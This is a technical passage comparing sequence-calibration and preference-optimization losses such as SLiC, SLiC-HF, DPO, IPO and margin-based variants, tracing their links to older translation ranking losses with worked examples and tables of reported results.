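A and B are almost equally good, but the rank loss requires A to lead by 2, while the margin loss requires only 0.2. The reward loss, like minimum risk training, compares each candidate with the weighted average, here 0.55, instead of comparing pairs. It raises the candidates that are better than this average, with a push that also depends on their probability. B has 67% of the probability and A has 24%, so B would rise more than A and the wrongly ordered pair would end up slightly further apart if each log-probability could move freely. Maximizing the expected reward is therefore a different goal from ranking the candidates.

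### What the ablation found

Zhao and colleagues compared the losses on four summarization datasets, using a PEGASUS model with about 500 million parameters. They tuned the learning rate for each loss, and $\beta$ for the three losses that use it. The gains are relative improvements over the fine-tuned model in a combined ROUGE score on validation data.

| Calibration loss | Predecessor | Gain |
|---|---|---|
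| Rank | Constant-margin hinge | 4.27% |
| Margin | Cost-scaled hinge | 3.63% |
| List rank | BRIO | 3.49% |
| Reward | Expected risk | 3.47% |

This nearly reverses the order in Edunov and colleagues' translation experiments, where Risk scored highest and the two cost-scaled hinge losses scored lowest. They did not test a constant margin.

The differences are small, and there are no standard deviations to judge them by. Three other comparisons in the SLiC paper each include a run with the reward loss and the same candidates, similarity function and regularizer, but with a fixed learning rate. The gains in those runs were 3.20%, 3.70% and 3.96%, which vary by more than the rank loss's lead over the margin loss. The rank loss had the higher ROUGE-1 on three datasets, but the margin loss was ahead on a collection of Reddit stories, by 30.8 to 30.3.

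The regularizer mattered somewhat more than the choice among the last three losses. With the rank loss and fixed settings, the gain was 3.48% without a regularizer, 4.06% with token-level cross-entropy on the target, and 4.09% with a penalty on the KL divergence from the fine-tuned model, so about 85% of the improvement came from the calibration loss alone. The starting checkpoint mattered more than the regularizer. When Zhao and colleagues chose the fine-tuned checkpoint by how well it predicted the validation texts instead of by its ROUGE score, the gain rose from 3.96% to 4.93%. The similarity function mattered most. Comparing texts by token embeddings, which ignore each word's context, gave a gain of 1.64%, compared with 3.20% for the model's internal representations and 3.26% for ROUGE.

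Zhao and colleagues applied the rank loss, with the KL regularizer and $\beta$ set to 10, to a model with 2 billion parameters. The calibrated model matched or exceeded the best earlier results on eight tasks, including question answering and question generation. On CNN/DailyMail, its ROUGE-1 rose from 44.3 to 48.0, slightly above BRIO's. SLiC also largely corrected the ranking problem. On the Reddit stories, widening the beam from 1 to 20 lowered the fine-tuned model's ROUGE-1 from 27.8 to 24.1, but the calibrated model's stayed at 30.0. They used the reward loss in that experiment, so it too can improve the ranking in practice, despite its different goal. They also reported that calibrated models no longer needed length normalization during decoding.

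### Why the constant margin may have won

Zhao and colleagues took the result to mean that the relative order of the candidates matters more than how similar each one is to the target. Their table only partly supports this, because list rank also uses only the order, yet it gained slightly less than the margin loss.

The shape of the hinge suggests another explanation. A hinge pushes equally hard on every pair short of its margin, so the margin's size only determines when the push stops. Candidates from a single beam search tend to resemble one another, and many pairs will differ little in their similarity to the reference. A margin scaled by that difference stops separating such a pair almost as soon as the order is right. A constant margin keeps separating the pair until there is a clear gap in likelihood, which may make the order more likely to hold on new inputs. Raising $\beta$ in the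 margin loss would widen the small margins and the large ones by the same factor.

Differences between inputs could also matter. In one of their translation experiments, Edunov and colleagues divided the BLEU scores in each candidate set by their range, because short sentences had a wider range and would otherwise have dominated the updates. SLiC's margin loss does not rescale the similarities this way, so inputs with widely varying candidates have larger margins, whereas a constant margin is the same for every input.

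Noise in the metric is a less convincing explanation. *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?* (2023) suggests that small differences in automatic metrics may be meaningless. If so, the constant margin should do worse, because it forces near-ties as far apart as pairs that really differ in quality.

A constant margin also has to be the right size. *Alleviating Exposure Bias via Contrastive Learning for Abstractive Text Summarization* (Sun and Li, 2021) used one between the human-written summary and a generated one, and found that its results depended heavily on the margin's value.

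*LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by several of the SLiC researchers, favors using the values of the quality scores as well as their order. A loss based only on order treats scores of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 the same as 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. *LiPO* multiplies the logistic loss for each pair by a weight that depends on the gap in quality and on the candidates' current ranks. In a test on dialogue, a language model acting as judge preferred the weighted model's answers to the fine-tuning targets 47.9% of the time, compared with 44.8% without the weights and 42.1% for a constant-margin hinge. On Reddit summaries, the three were within about one point of one another. The weight multiplies the loss and doesn't change the margin, so it is more like slack rescaling than like SLiC's margin loss.

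### Human preferences in place of similarity

*SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) replaced similarity to a target with human preference. It kept the rank loss, with a margin of 1, and the token-level regularizer, because both were simple and suited pairwise data. The data showed which summary someone preferred but not by how much, so there was no cost difference to scale a margin with.

"SLiC-HF: Sequence Likelihood Calibration with Human Feedback" describes two ways to use the Reddit comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. SLiC-HF-direct trains on the compared summaries, which other models had written. SLiC-HF-sample-rank generates eight new summaries per post from the fine-tuned model. A separate ranking model, trained on the human comparisons, then compares the eight in a knockout tournament, and each of the seven matches yields a preference pair.

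The table gives the results for a model with 770 million parameters. The win rate is how often the ranking model placed that model's summaries above human-written ones.

| Training | Average words | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 23.6 | 45.0% |
| Further fine-tuning on the summaries people preferred | 31.2 | 51.7% |
| Further fine-tuning on the best of eight samples | 28.3 | 65.4% |
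| SLiC-HF-direct | 41.0 | 82.9% |
| SLiC-HF-sample-rank | 38.0 | 86.2% |

Both fine-tuning methods use only the better summaries. The much higher win rates below them suggest that the model learned a great deal from the comparison with worse summaries. But the ranking model's scores are biased toward SLiC-HF-sample-rank, since the same model also chose the training pairs. Human raters also preferred SLiC-HF. When shown four summaries of each of 100 posts, they chose the one from SLiC-HF 73% of the time, the human-written one 13%, and the one from each of the two fine-tuned models 5%.

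The direct version was less stable. Its loss fell as expected, but its summaries kept getting longer. Zhao and colleagues suspected that this happened because the summaries from other models were too unlike the model's own. The 82.9% comes from a checkpoint, selected using the ranking model, from before the summaries had grown too long.

Raters also compared SLiC-HF with the 6-billion-parameter RLHF model from Stiennon and colleagues, and preferred SLiC-HF 66% of the time. Its summaries were about four words longer on average, and the two models were similar when the comparison controlled for length. When SLiC-HF used a reward model that scored summaries one at a time instead of the ranking model, raters preferred it 56% of the time, which was not statistically significant. SLiC-HF had a clearer practical advantage in memory use. RLHF kept four models of the same size in memory during training,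 while SLiC-HF needed one because it generated and ranked all its candidates beforehand.

Later work kept the constant-margin hinge but sometimes dropped the regularizer. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, left it out because it did not significantly improve their results. They also tried scoring each response by its likelihood relative to the reference model, as DPO does. When they trained directly on human comparisons of dialogue, this raised the win rate over the fine-tuning targets from 36% to 50%. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) still analyzes this hinge alongside DPO.

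### Which earlier work the papers cite

The links to the translation literature weakened with each paper.

| Earlier work | Cited in BRIO | Cited in SLiC | Cited in SLiC-HF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Och (MERT) | Yes | No | No |
| Taskar and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Gimpel and Smith (softmax-margin) | Yes | No | No |
| Hopkins and May (PRO) | Yes | No | No |
| Shen and colleagues (MRT) | Yes | No | No |
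| Wiseman and Rush | Yes | No | No |
| Edunov and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| BRIO | – | Yes | Yes |

Liu and colleagues credited BRIO's loss to Hopkins and May and to a 2020 paper on extractive summarization by Zhong and colleagues. *CoNT* (2022), which trained text generators with the same kind of margin, attributes the rank-distance rule to Zhong's group. *BRIDO* (2025), a later summarization paper, also credits Hopkins and May and allows the margin to follow the difference in either rank or score.

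The SLiC paper credits its reward loss to Edunov and colleagues and its list rank loss to BRIO, but gives no source for the rank and margin losses. It also thanks David Grangier, one of Edunov's coauthors, for early discussions. The later SLiC-HF paper has a shorter reference list, with 22 entries. The only one on machine translation is for Google's 2016 neural system, which the paper mentions as an example of reinforcement learning on BLEU.

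## Are DPO, IPO and the hinge loss old ranking losses with a new score?

Unlike SLiC-HF, which grew out of work on summarization, DPO and IPO came from the theory of reinforcement learning from human feedback, but their formulas also resemble older ranking losses. For each pair of outputs, DPO minimizes the same function of a score difference that PRO minimized in 2011. Only the score differs. PRO uses a weighted sum of features, while DPO uses the change in a response's log-probability from the reference model.

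### PRO as a logistic preference loss

PRO represents each pair of translations by the difference vector $v = h(e,f) - h(e',f)$, labeled +1, and its reverse $-v$, labeled −1. Logistic regression gives an example $v$ with label $\ell$ the loss $\log(1+e^{-\ell\,w\cdot v})$. In the reversed example the two minus signs cancel, so both examples have the same loss, and together they contribute

$$2\log\big(1+e^{-[s(e)-s(e')]}\big), \qquad s(e) = w\cdot h(e,f).$$

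The factor of 2 does not affect which weights are best. Putting $\beta\Delta(y)$ in place of $s(e)$ gives the DPO loss.

This match requires a logistic classifier. Hopkins and May do not write out the loss and note only that it depends on the classifier. But their main results came from MegaM, for which they cite Hal Daumé's 2004 notes on optimizing logistic regression. They got similar results with the Stanford maximum entropy classifier (maximum entropy is another name for logistic regression). With a support vector machine, PRO instead matches the hinge loss of SLiC-HF.

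The two methods are even closer if DPO is applied to a log-linear translation system. There, a translation's log-probability is $w\cdot h(e,f)$ minus a normalizer that is the same for every translation of the sentence. If $w_0$ stands for the starting weights, the normalizers cancel and DPO's score difference becomes

$$\beta\,(w-w_0)\cdot\big[h(y_w,f)-h(y_l,f)\big].$$

Suppose PRO's classifier, trained on the same pairs, finds the weights $w'$. The DPO loss is then lowest at $w = w_0 + w'/\beta$. PRO moves one tenth of the way from the old weights $w_0$ to the classifier's, which gives $0.9\,w_0 + 0.1\,w'$. With $\beta = 10$, the only difference is that PRO also shrinks the old weights by a tenth. Hopkins and May added this averaging step for stability, because their classifier's loss doesn't include the weights of the previous round. The DPO loss includes the old weights through the reference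 model.

### Why near-certain preferences are a problem for DPO

When a model can order every pair correctly, no finite weights minimize the logistic loss. In the French example, doubling the weights from −2 and 1 to −4 and 2 lowers the total loss on PRO's five pairs from 0.145 to 0.018, and larger weights lower it further. Larger weights are mostly harmless in a translation system, because the decoder uses only the order of the scores. But a language model samples from its probabilities, so the same growth can concentrate nearly all the probability on one response.

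Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, first posted in October 2023, analyzed this weakness and proposed IPO as a remedy. They start from a general objective,

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[\Psi\big(p^*(y \succ y')\big)\big] - \tau\,\text{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $y$ comes from the model in training, $y'$ comes from the model that produced the data, and $p^*$ is the probability that a person prefers $y$. The function $\Psi$ can be any function that never decreases, and $\tau$ plays the role of DPO's $\beta$. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, choosing the log-odds, $\Psi(q) = \log(q/(1-q))$, gives the same best policy as RLHF and DPO.

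The log-odds grow quickly when a preference is already strong. Raising a preference from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31 to its log-odds, slightly more than the 2.20 added by raising it from 50% to 90%. At 100% the log-odds are infinite, and no finite KL penalty can balance an infinite reward, so the best policy gives the dispreferred response a probability of zero, whatever the value of $\tau$.

Such certainty is common in preference data even when people disagree. If 80% of people would choose a response, three raters will choose it unanimously 51% of the time. A pair with only one judgment always looks unanimous. Azar and colleagues argue that this does less damage in standard RLHF, because developers regularize the separate reward model, which keeps its rewards finite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks that protection.

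### IPO's finite target

IPO sets $\Psi(q) = q$, which cannot exceed one. With $g = \Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)$ for the gap between the two responses' changes in log-probability, the loss for a preference pair is

$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(g - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2.$$

The target $1/(2\tau)$ comes from using each pair in both orders. With the preferred output first, the target for the gap is $1/\tau$, and in the reverse order it is zero. The average of the two squared errors is lowest when the gap is halfway between these targets. With $\tau = 0.1$, the combined target is 5, and the loss pulls a larger gap back down.

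The table shows the gap that minimizes each loss when many people judge the same pair and a share $p$ of them choose the preferred response. For DPO the gap is the log-odds of that choice divided by $\beta$, and for IPO it is $(2p-1)/(2\tau)$.

| Share choosing the preferred response | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, τ = 0.1 | IPO, τ = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 | 12.0 |
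| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 | 19.6 |
| 100% | No limit | 5.0 | 20.0 |

The last column is included because equal values of $\beta$ and $\tau$ do not constrain the model equally. Tang and colleagues showed that near the start of training, when the gap is small, every smooth loss of this kind behaves approximately like a squared loss. Their formula approximates DPO as IPO with $\tau = \beta/4$. With that setting, the two methods give nearly the same results for mild preferences and diverge only when people are almost unanimous.

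Squared losses also predate IPO in this area. In 2012, Bazrafshan, Chung and Gildea replaced PRO's classifier with least squares, a method they called tuning as linear regression. For each pair, the target for the score difference is the difference in sentence-level quality. In the French example, "he does not go" has a gold score of 0.42 and "he goes not" has 0.28, so the target is 0.14. For "he does not go" and "she not go", it is 0.30. IPO uses the same target for every pair, because its data record which response people preferred but not by how much. In this respect, the older method is closer than IPO to the cost-scaled margins of structured prediction.

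### What the experiments show

Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on choices among a few abstract options, with no text. The simplest case has two options, one of which always beats the other, and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%. Their formula for IPO gives the winner a probability of 99% when $\tau$ is 0.1, 62% when it is 1 and 51% when it is 10. DPO gives the winner 100% at every value of $\tau$. They also trained both methods on three options in a strict order, with one judgment per pair, and repeated each run ten times. DPO always converged on the top option, while IPO stayed near the reference model when $\tau$ was large.

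In a test with four options, the fourth beat each of the others 75% of the time. The first beat the second 99% of the time but lost to each of the other two 75% of the time. With $\tau = 0.1$, IPO chose the fourth option and DPO chose the first, which Azar and colleagues attribute to the lopsided 99%. But if all pairs occur equally often, the minimum of the DPO loss ranks the options by average win rate, which is 75% for the fourth and just under 50% for the first. That minimum would also favor the fourth option, so DPO's reported choice may have depended on how Azar and colleagues sampled the pairs or how long they trained.

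Tang's group, which included most of the IPO researchers, ran a larger test on summarization. They had an 11-billion-parameter model relabel the preference data and used the same model as the final judge. They then trained smaller models with six loss functions, including logistic, hinge and squared, and a range of values for $\beta$. All six reached similar best results, at a similar KL divergence from the starting model. The squared loss did best with $\beta$ around 1, and most of the others with $\beta$ around 10. When the group used the original human labels and PaLM 2 as the judge, the losses again performed about equally well, and the choice of $\beta$ mattered more than the choice of loss.

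So the logistic loss's lack of a limit on the gap did not make it clearly worse in practice, partly because training ends long before the gap becomes infinite. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, points out that $\beta$ also multiplies DPO's gradient. At the first step, the loss changes with the gap at a rate of $\beta/2$, so a small $\beta$ slows training. Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a fixed learning rate. The final KL divergence per token was 0.83 with $\beta = 0.002$ but only 0.54 with $\beta = 0.01$, and with a much smaller $\beta$ the model hardly changed. In theory a smaller $\beta$ always allows more change, but here the number and size of the training steps also limited how much the model could change.

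### One formula and one worked pair

Tang and colleagues write DPO, IPO and the hinge loss in a common form, generalized preference optimization (GPO):

$$L = f\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)]\big).$$

The curve $f$ is usually convex and must slope downward at zero. Tang and colleagues prove that the best policy under this loss is also the best RLHF policy for a reward function fitted with the same $f$. DPO's score, which comes from the KL penalty, therefore works with curves other than the logistic one. They took three more curves from older work on classification, including the exponential loss of the AdaBoost algorithm, and found no existing preference method that used them.

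Their hinge loss differs from the published one because Zhao and colleagues used plain log-probabilities in SLiC-HF. The next table therefore lists the score and the curve separately.

| Method | Score of an output | Curve | Lead at which the push stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRO with MegaM | Weighted sum of features | Logistic | None |
| PRO with a support vector machine | Weighted sum of features | Hinge | 1 |
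| Tuning as linear regression | Weighted sum of features | Squared | The difference in quality |
| SLiC-HF | Log-probability | Hinge | 1 |
| DPO | β times the change in log-probability | Logistic | None |
| IPO | Change in log-probability | Squared | 1/(2τ) |

An invented pair shows how much the score matters. These are its log-probabilities:

| | Preferred response | Dispreferred response | Difference |
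|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −40 | −36 | −4 |
| Model in training | −38 | −37 | −1 |
| Change | +2 | −1 | +3 |

The reference model considered the dispreferred response about 55 times as likely as the preferred one. The model in training still considers it 2.7 times as likely. With $\beta$ and $\tau$ both at 0.1 and a hinge margin of 1, the losses are:

| Loss | Calculation | Value | Push on the difference |
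|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + e^(−0.1 × 3)) | 0.554 | 0.043 |
| IPO | (3 − 5)² | 4 | 4 |
| SLiC-HF hinge | 1 − (−1) | 2 | 1 |

The push is the rate at which the loss falls as the model's own difference rises. As in the example about boiling eggs, only the loss on plain log-probabilities treats the pair as wrongly ordered. IPO still has a large push because its target gap is 5.

The values are not comparable between losses, and they differ even between versions of IPO. The conference paper multiplies the square by $\tau$, which gives 0.4 for this pair, and the GPO form gives 0.16. All three versions of IPO have their minimum at a gap of 5.

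With $\tau = 0.1$, IPO raises the model's own difference until it reaches −4 + 5 = 1, so the model would end up favoring the preferred response. With $\tau = 0.2$, the target gap is only 2.5, so the difference would stop rising at −1.5. The model in the example is already above that point, so IPO would move it back toward the dispreferred response.

### The reference model as a margin

DPO depends on the reference model in a similar way. Write $\delta$ for the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the dispreferred one. The DPO loss is then

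$$\log\big(1+e^{\beta(\delta_{\text{ref}}-\delta_\theta)}\big).$$

DPO's loss is the shifted logistic curve of softmax-margin, with the reference model's difference as the margin. In softmax-margin, the margin came from the cost of the worse output, so it was positive. In DPO it can have either sign, and here it is −4.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, make this argument formally. They show that as $\beta$ grows, the DPO loss divided by $\beta$ approaches the hinge

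$$\max(0,\; \delta_{\text{ref}}-\delta_\theta).$$

If the difference is −4 for the reference model and −1 for the current model, this hinge loss is already zero, even though the current model still ranks the response that people rejected higher. Yang and colleagues use the term "undesirable solution space" for such cases, where a model has improved on the reference model but still ranks the two responses in the wrong order.

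At ordinary settings, DPO is much softer than this hinge. Its push, as a fraction of the maximum, is $\sigma(-\beta g)$, which is 0.50 at the start of training. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is still 0.40 when the example pair reaches a tie, so further training would probably move the model past the tie. With a reference difference of −47, however, the push has fallen to 0.009 by the time the two responses are tied. Differences this large are not unusual. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model, Yang and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 46.7 across the preference pairs.

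They also claim that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the reference model's difference is above $-[r(y_w)-r(y_l)]/\beta$ for every pair, and found that 45.5% of the pairs fail this condition. The example pair shows why the condition is questionable. Suppose the preferred response has a reward lead of 0.2. The best RLHF policy then has a difference of −4 + 0.2/0.1 = −2, so it still favors the dispreferred response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a lead of 0.2 means that people choose the preferred response 55% of the time, and the DPO loss over many such judgments also has its minimum at −2. Azar and colleagues prove that the two methods agree in general, as long as the best-fitting rewards are finite. The methods differ when every pair has one fixed label, because DPO's minimum is then at infinity, but this also happens when the margin is positive.

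The 45.5% may also overstate how often the reference model is wrong about quality. Longer responses tend to have lower log-probabilities, so a good, detailed answer can have a negative difference just because of its length.

Yang and colleagues provide evidence that a poor reference model hurts DPO. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected responses from 20% of the data, used the result as the reference model, and trained on the remaining pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with those of a fixed opponent, DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 17.2%. Their method, constrained preference optimization, which adds a positive amount to each margin, reached 27.6%. In a more direct test, they raised all negative margins to zero and otherwise left DPO unchanged. This version reached 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for their method, but they do not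 give a result for ordinary DPO under the same judge, so the test does not show whether removing the negative margins helped.

### What the new score adds

The new score changes what training produces. PRO's classifier finds weights that order translations well, and a decoder then uses them to search for the best translation. In DPO, the trained model is itself the solution to an objective that balances reward against distance from the reference model. The score also starts at zero for every response, so DPO does not first have to overcome the reference model's own ranking.

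PRO and the translation margin losses already used only the difference between scores. This is harmless in a linear system, but in a language model it lets the probabilities of both responses fall together. Earlier methods also kept the new model close to the old one, MIRA by penalizing changes to the weights and PRO by averaging. DPO measures the change in log-probabilities rather than in weights, which makes more sense for a network with billions of parameters.

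There is some evidence that the score matters more than the curve. In the main comparison by Yang and colleagues, which used the original Llama model as the reference, the length-controlled win rate was 25.1% for DPO, 20.4% for IPO and 15.1% for SLiC-HF, up from 13.5% before preference training. Only SLiC-HF does not use the new score. Liu, Zhao and colleagues had also obtained a large improvement by switching the hinge loss from plain log-probabilities to DPO's score. DPO and IPO share a score, so the gap between them does not fit this pattern, but it could be due to their settings.

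### Direct descent or shared ancestors?

Hopkins and May credit the pairwise approach to research on learning to rank, which trains search engines and similar systems to order their results. The earliest paper they cite for it is a 1999 one by Herbrich, Graepel and Obermayer, who used support vector machines. They also cite a 2005 paper by Burges and colleagues, which applied the logistic loss to differences between scores. This method is closer in form to DPO than PRO is, because the scores come from a neural network.

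The preference papers took other routes. Rafailov and colleagues started from the Bradley-Terry model of 1952 and the RLHF objective. For rankings of more than two responses, they used the Plackett-Luce model, another statistical model that is decades old. Tang and colleagues started from binary classification and cite the 1995 paper on support vector machines by Cortes and Vapnik. The reference lists reflect these different starting points:

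| Earlier work | Cited in PRO | Cited in DPO | Cited in IPO | Cited in GPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley and Terry, 1952 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cortes and Vapnik, 1995 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Herbrich and colleagues, 1999 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Och (MERT), 2003 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Burges and colleagues, 2005 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hopkins and May (PRO), 2011 | – | No | No | No |
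| Ranzato and colleagues, 2015 | – | Yes | No | No |
| SLiC-HF, 2023 | – | No | Yes | Yes |

The DPO paper cites some work on sequence-level training and translation, including Ranzato's paper and a 2018 study by Kreutzer and colleagues of human feedback for translation. But it cites both as examples of reinforcement learning, the approach DPO was designed to replace, and does not mention the ranking methods that its loss resembles.

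Common sources explain DPO's resemblance to older ranking losses better than direct influence does. DPO's derivation does not depend on PRO, and the logistic loss for pairs was common in statistics and machine learning long before 2023 and already used in reward models. The same explanation probably holds for IPO, whose squared loss follows from its own objective. A missing citation does not rule out influence, since researchers may know an idea without remembering where they learned it.

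Citations document the hinge loss's descent from earlier work. BRIO cites Hopkins and May, the SLiC papers cite BRIO, and the IPO and GPO papers cite SLiC-HF. This chain connects PRO to the newer losses through summarization research, although none of the three preference papers in the table cites PRO directly. Yang and colleagues, who interpret DPO as a ranking loss, cite Burges and a 2007 paper on learning to rank that Hopkins and May also cite, but they do not cite PRO.

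## Do margins for preference strength repeat the old cost-scaled margin?

The max-margin losses for translation required the better output to outscore the other by more when the other was much worse. SLiC-HF, DPO and IPO use only which of the two responses was preferred. Some datasets also record preference strength, and since 2023 researchers have used it to vary the margin again.

### Ratings in the Llama 2 reward model

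For its Llama 2 chat models, Meta asked annotators to choose the better of two answers and rate it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which included "unsure"). *Llama 2* (2023) describes a reward model loss that subtracts a margin $m$, which is larger for stronger ratings:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big).$$

This is softmax-margin for two outputs, with the rating in place of the cost. In Lambert's example, two answers are rated 5 and 2 on a five-point scale, so the margin is 3. If the preferred answer's reward is 3 higher, the loss is 0.69, the same as for equal rewards without the margin. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) reports that UltraRM, another reward model, also used a margin of this kind.

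Meta trained reward models with no margins, with a set of small margins, and with a set of larger ones. The margins made the reward model more accurate on pairs that annotators had rated as clearly different, and the larger set helped more. The margins also pushed the rewards toward two extremes.

The formula explains the extreme rewards. Suppose 90% of people prefer one answer. Without a margin, the loss is lowest when that answer's reward is 2.2 higher than the other's, which the Bradley-Terry model converts to 90%. If every judgment has a margin of 3, including those of the people who disagree, the loss is lowest at a difference of 5.1, which corresponds to 99.4%. The reward model may still order the answers correctly, but its rewards overstate how much people agree. This matters in RLHF because the model trained on these rewards learns from their size as well as their order.

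Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3. According to Lambert, the team had seen the margin's benefit shrink as they scaled up. One possible reason is that a large dataset already contains some information about preference strength, since people disagree more often about answers of similar quality.

There is little evidence that a reward model needs a different margin for each pair. *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023) compared a constant margin with margins based on GPT-4's scores, and the two models ranked answers about equally well. However, the constant-margin model seemed more prone to overfitting on the style and length of machine-written answers. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) avoids the expense of human ratings by adjusting the margin to the reward model's confidence.

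*HelpSteer2-Preference* collected human ratings of preference strength but got its best Bradley-Terry results by multiplying each pair's loss by the rating. This weighting is closer to slack rescaling than to a cost-scaled margin.

### DPO with an offset

Amini and colleagues added a margin, which they call an offset, to DPO. Let $d = \beta[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]$ be the preferred response's lead in DPO's score, and $D$ the difference in quality between the two responses, as measured by a reward function or human ratings. Their loss is

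$$L = -\log\sigma(d - m), \qquad m = \alpha f(D),$$

where $f$ is an increasing function and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the offset. With $\alpha = 0$ this is ordinary DPO.

They justify the formula with a model of noisy rewards. Each response gets a random reward $R$, equal to its DPO score plus noise from a Gumbel distribution. The difference between two independent Gumbel variables has a logistic distribution, so

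$$P(R_w - R_l > 0) = \sigma(d), \qquad P(R_w - R_l > m) = \sigma(d - m).$$

DPO maximizes the probability that the preferred response has the higher noisy reward. With an offset, training maximizes the probability that this reward is higher by more than $m$. When the score difference $d$ equals $m$, this probability is only 50%, so the loss still pushes the scores apart and $d$ can grow past $m$.

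Amini and colleagues show that their loss equals softmax-margin for two responses, provided that the offset is never negative, because a cost cannot be negative. But their experiments mostly use $m = \log D$, which is negative whenever the quality gap is below 1. Substituting it into the loss gives

$$L = \log\big(1 + D\,e^{-d}\big).$$

For a small gap this is roughly $D\,e^{-d}$, so the gap multiplies the loss, as in slack rescaling. At the start of training, when $d$ is zero, the push on a pair is $D/(1+D)$, which is 0.01 for a gap of 0.01, 0.5 for a gap of 1 and 0.67 for a gap of 2. DPO's push at that point is 0.5 for every pair, so the logarithm weakens the push on close pairs much more than it strengthens the push on clear ones.

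How often the loss matches softmax-margin depends on the task. Movie reviews got a reward between 1.5 and 2 if a classifier judged them positive, and between 0 and 0.5 if it judged them negative. Two reviews with the same sentiment therefore had a negative offset, and only pairs with opposite sentiments met the condition. If the toxicity rewards were plain classifier probabilities, the gap between two rewards never exceeded 1, so no offset was positive. People scored summaries on a seven-point scale, so any two different scores were at least a point apart and the condition always held.

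### What the offset improved

In the first two tasks, Amini and colleagues trained models with many values of $\beta$ and plotted reward against KL divergence from the starting model. They then counted the runs on the Pareto front, where no other run was better on one measure without being worse on the other.

| Task and model | Preference pairs | Share of the front from DPO with an offset |
|---|---|---|
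| Positive reviews, GPT-2 Large | 5,000 | 100% |
| Positive reviews, GPT-2 Large | 7,500 | 66% |
| Positive reviews, GPT-2 Large | 10,000 | 100% |
| Less toxic text, GPT-Neo 2.7B | 8,000 | 100% |
| Less toxic text, GPT-Neo 2.7B | 9,000 | 100% |
| Less toxic text, GPT-Neo 2.7B | 10,000 | 57% |

With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, ordinary DPO hardly reduced toxicity, while the offset version cut it almost in half. With 10,000 pairs, DPO did nearly as well as the offset version.

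The version that uses the plain quality gap as the offset is the closest to the older loss, because its offset is always positive. It beat DPO, but it reached a reward of about 0.8 only at a KL divergence of about 1, compared with a divergence of 0.4 for the logarithmic offset. The logarithm's weaker push on close pairs may therefore explain much of the method's success.

The summarization results were less clear. A 6-billion-parameter model summarized 100 Reddit posts at five sampling temperatures, and GPT-4 compared its summaries with those from DPO. The offset version won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the comparisons, from the lowest temperature to the highest. With 100 posts, only the 62% result is more than two standard errors from 50%.

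None of these experiments tested DPO with the same offset for every pair. Amini and colleagues included SLiC-HF, which has a constant margin of 1, in the review task. With 7,500 pairs, SLiC-HF reached a reward of 0.81, compared with 0.83 for DPO and 0.87 for DPO with an offset. But SLiC-HF also differs from DPO in using plain log-probabilities and a hinge, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the margin.

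### Uncertainty as a reason for a smaller push

Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, also discuss softmax-margin but want the opposite effect. A high cost in softmax-margin strengthens the push on a pair, whereas they want to learn less from pairs whose quality is uncertain. They subtract each response's uncertainty $u$ from its reward in the RLHF objective. The derivation of DPO then leads to

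$$L = -\log\sigma\big(d + u(y_w) - u(y_l)\big).$$

Uncertainty about the preferred response weakens the training update, while uncertainty about the dispreferred response strengthens it. If both are equally uncertain, the terms cancel and the pair counts as much as any other. To prevent this, Houliston and colleagues also tried adding the two uncertainties, and multiplying each response's DPO score by a factor that grows with its uncertainty.

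They trained GPT-2 Medium on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues and measured uncertainty by the disagreement among five reward models. They also used the average of these models' scores as the final test. DPO scored −0.001, while the best runs of the three versions scored 0.021 with the difference in uncertainties, 0.042 with the sum and 0.099 with multiplication. The standard errors were about 0.011, so the version with the difference did not clearly improve on DPO. On the 50 most ambiguous prompts, the version with the sum did worse than DPO at all three strengths they tried.

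These scores are weak evidence of quality. The reward models agreed with the human labels on only 67% of test pairs. When a user asked which herbs could cure cancer, the models gave 0.65 to the answer people had preferred, which advised against using herbs, and 3.13 to a garbled list of remedies that included "Lampshade".

### Margins that adapt to each pair

Two methods from 2025 adjust the learning signal for each pair automatically, but in different directions.

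*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sets each pair's margin by how strongly the model in training already favors the preferred response over the other. Pairs with a stronger preference get a larger margin, on the assumption that their labels are more reliable. A penalty keeps the margins near a common value.

This is the most direct test against a tuned constant margin. Sun and colleagues added their method to SimPO, which uses one margin for all pairs, and tuned both. The table shows the average of three win rates, two from AlpacaEval 2 and one from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 prompts.

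| Model | SimPO, constant margin | SimPO, adaptive margin |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44.1 | 47.1 |
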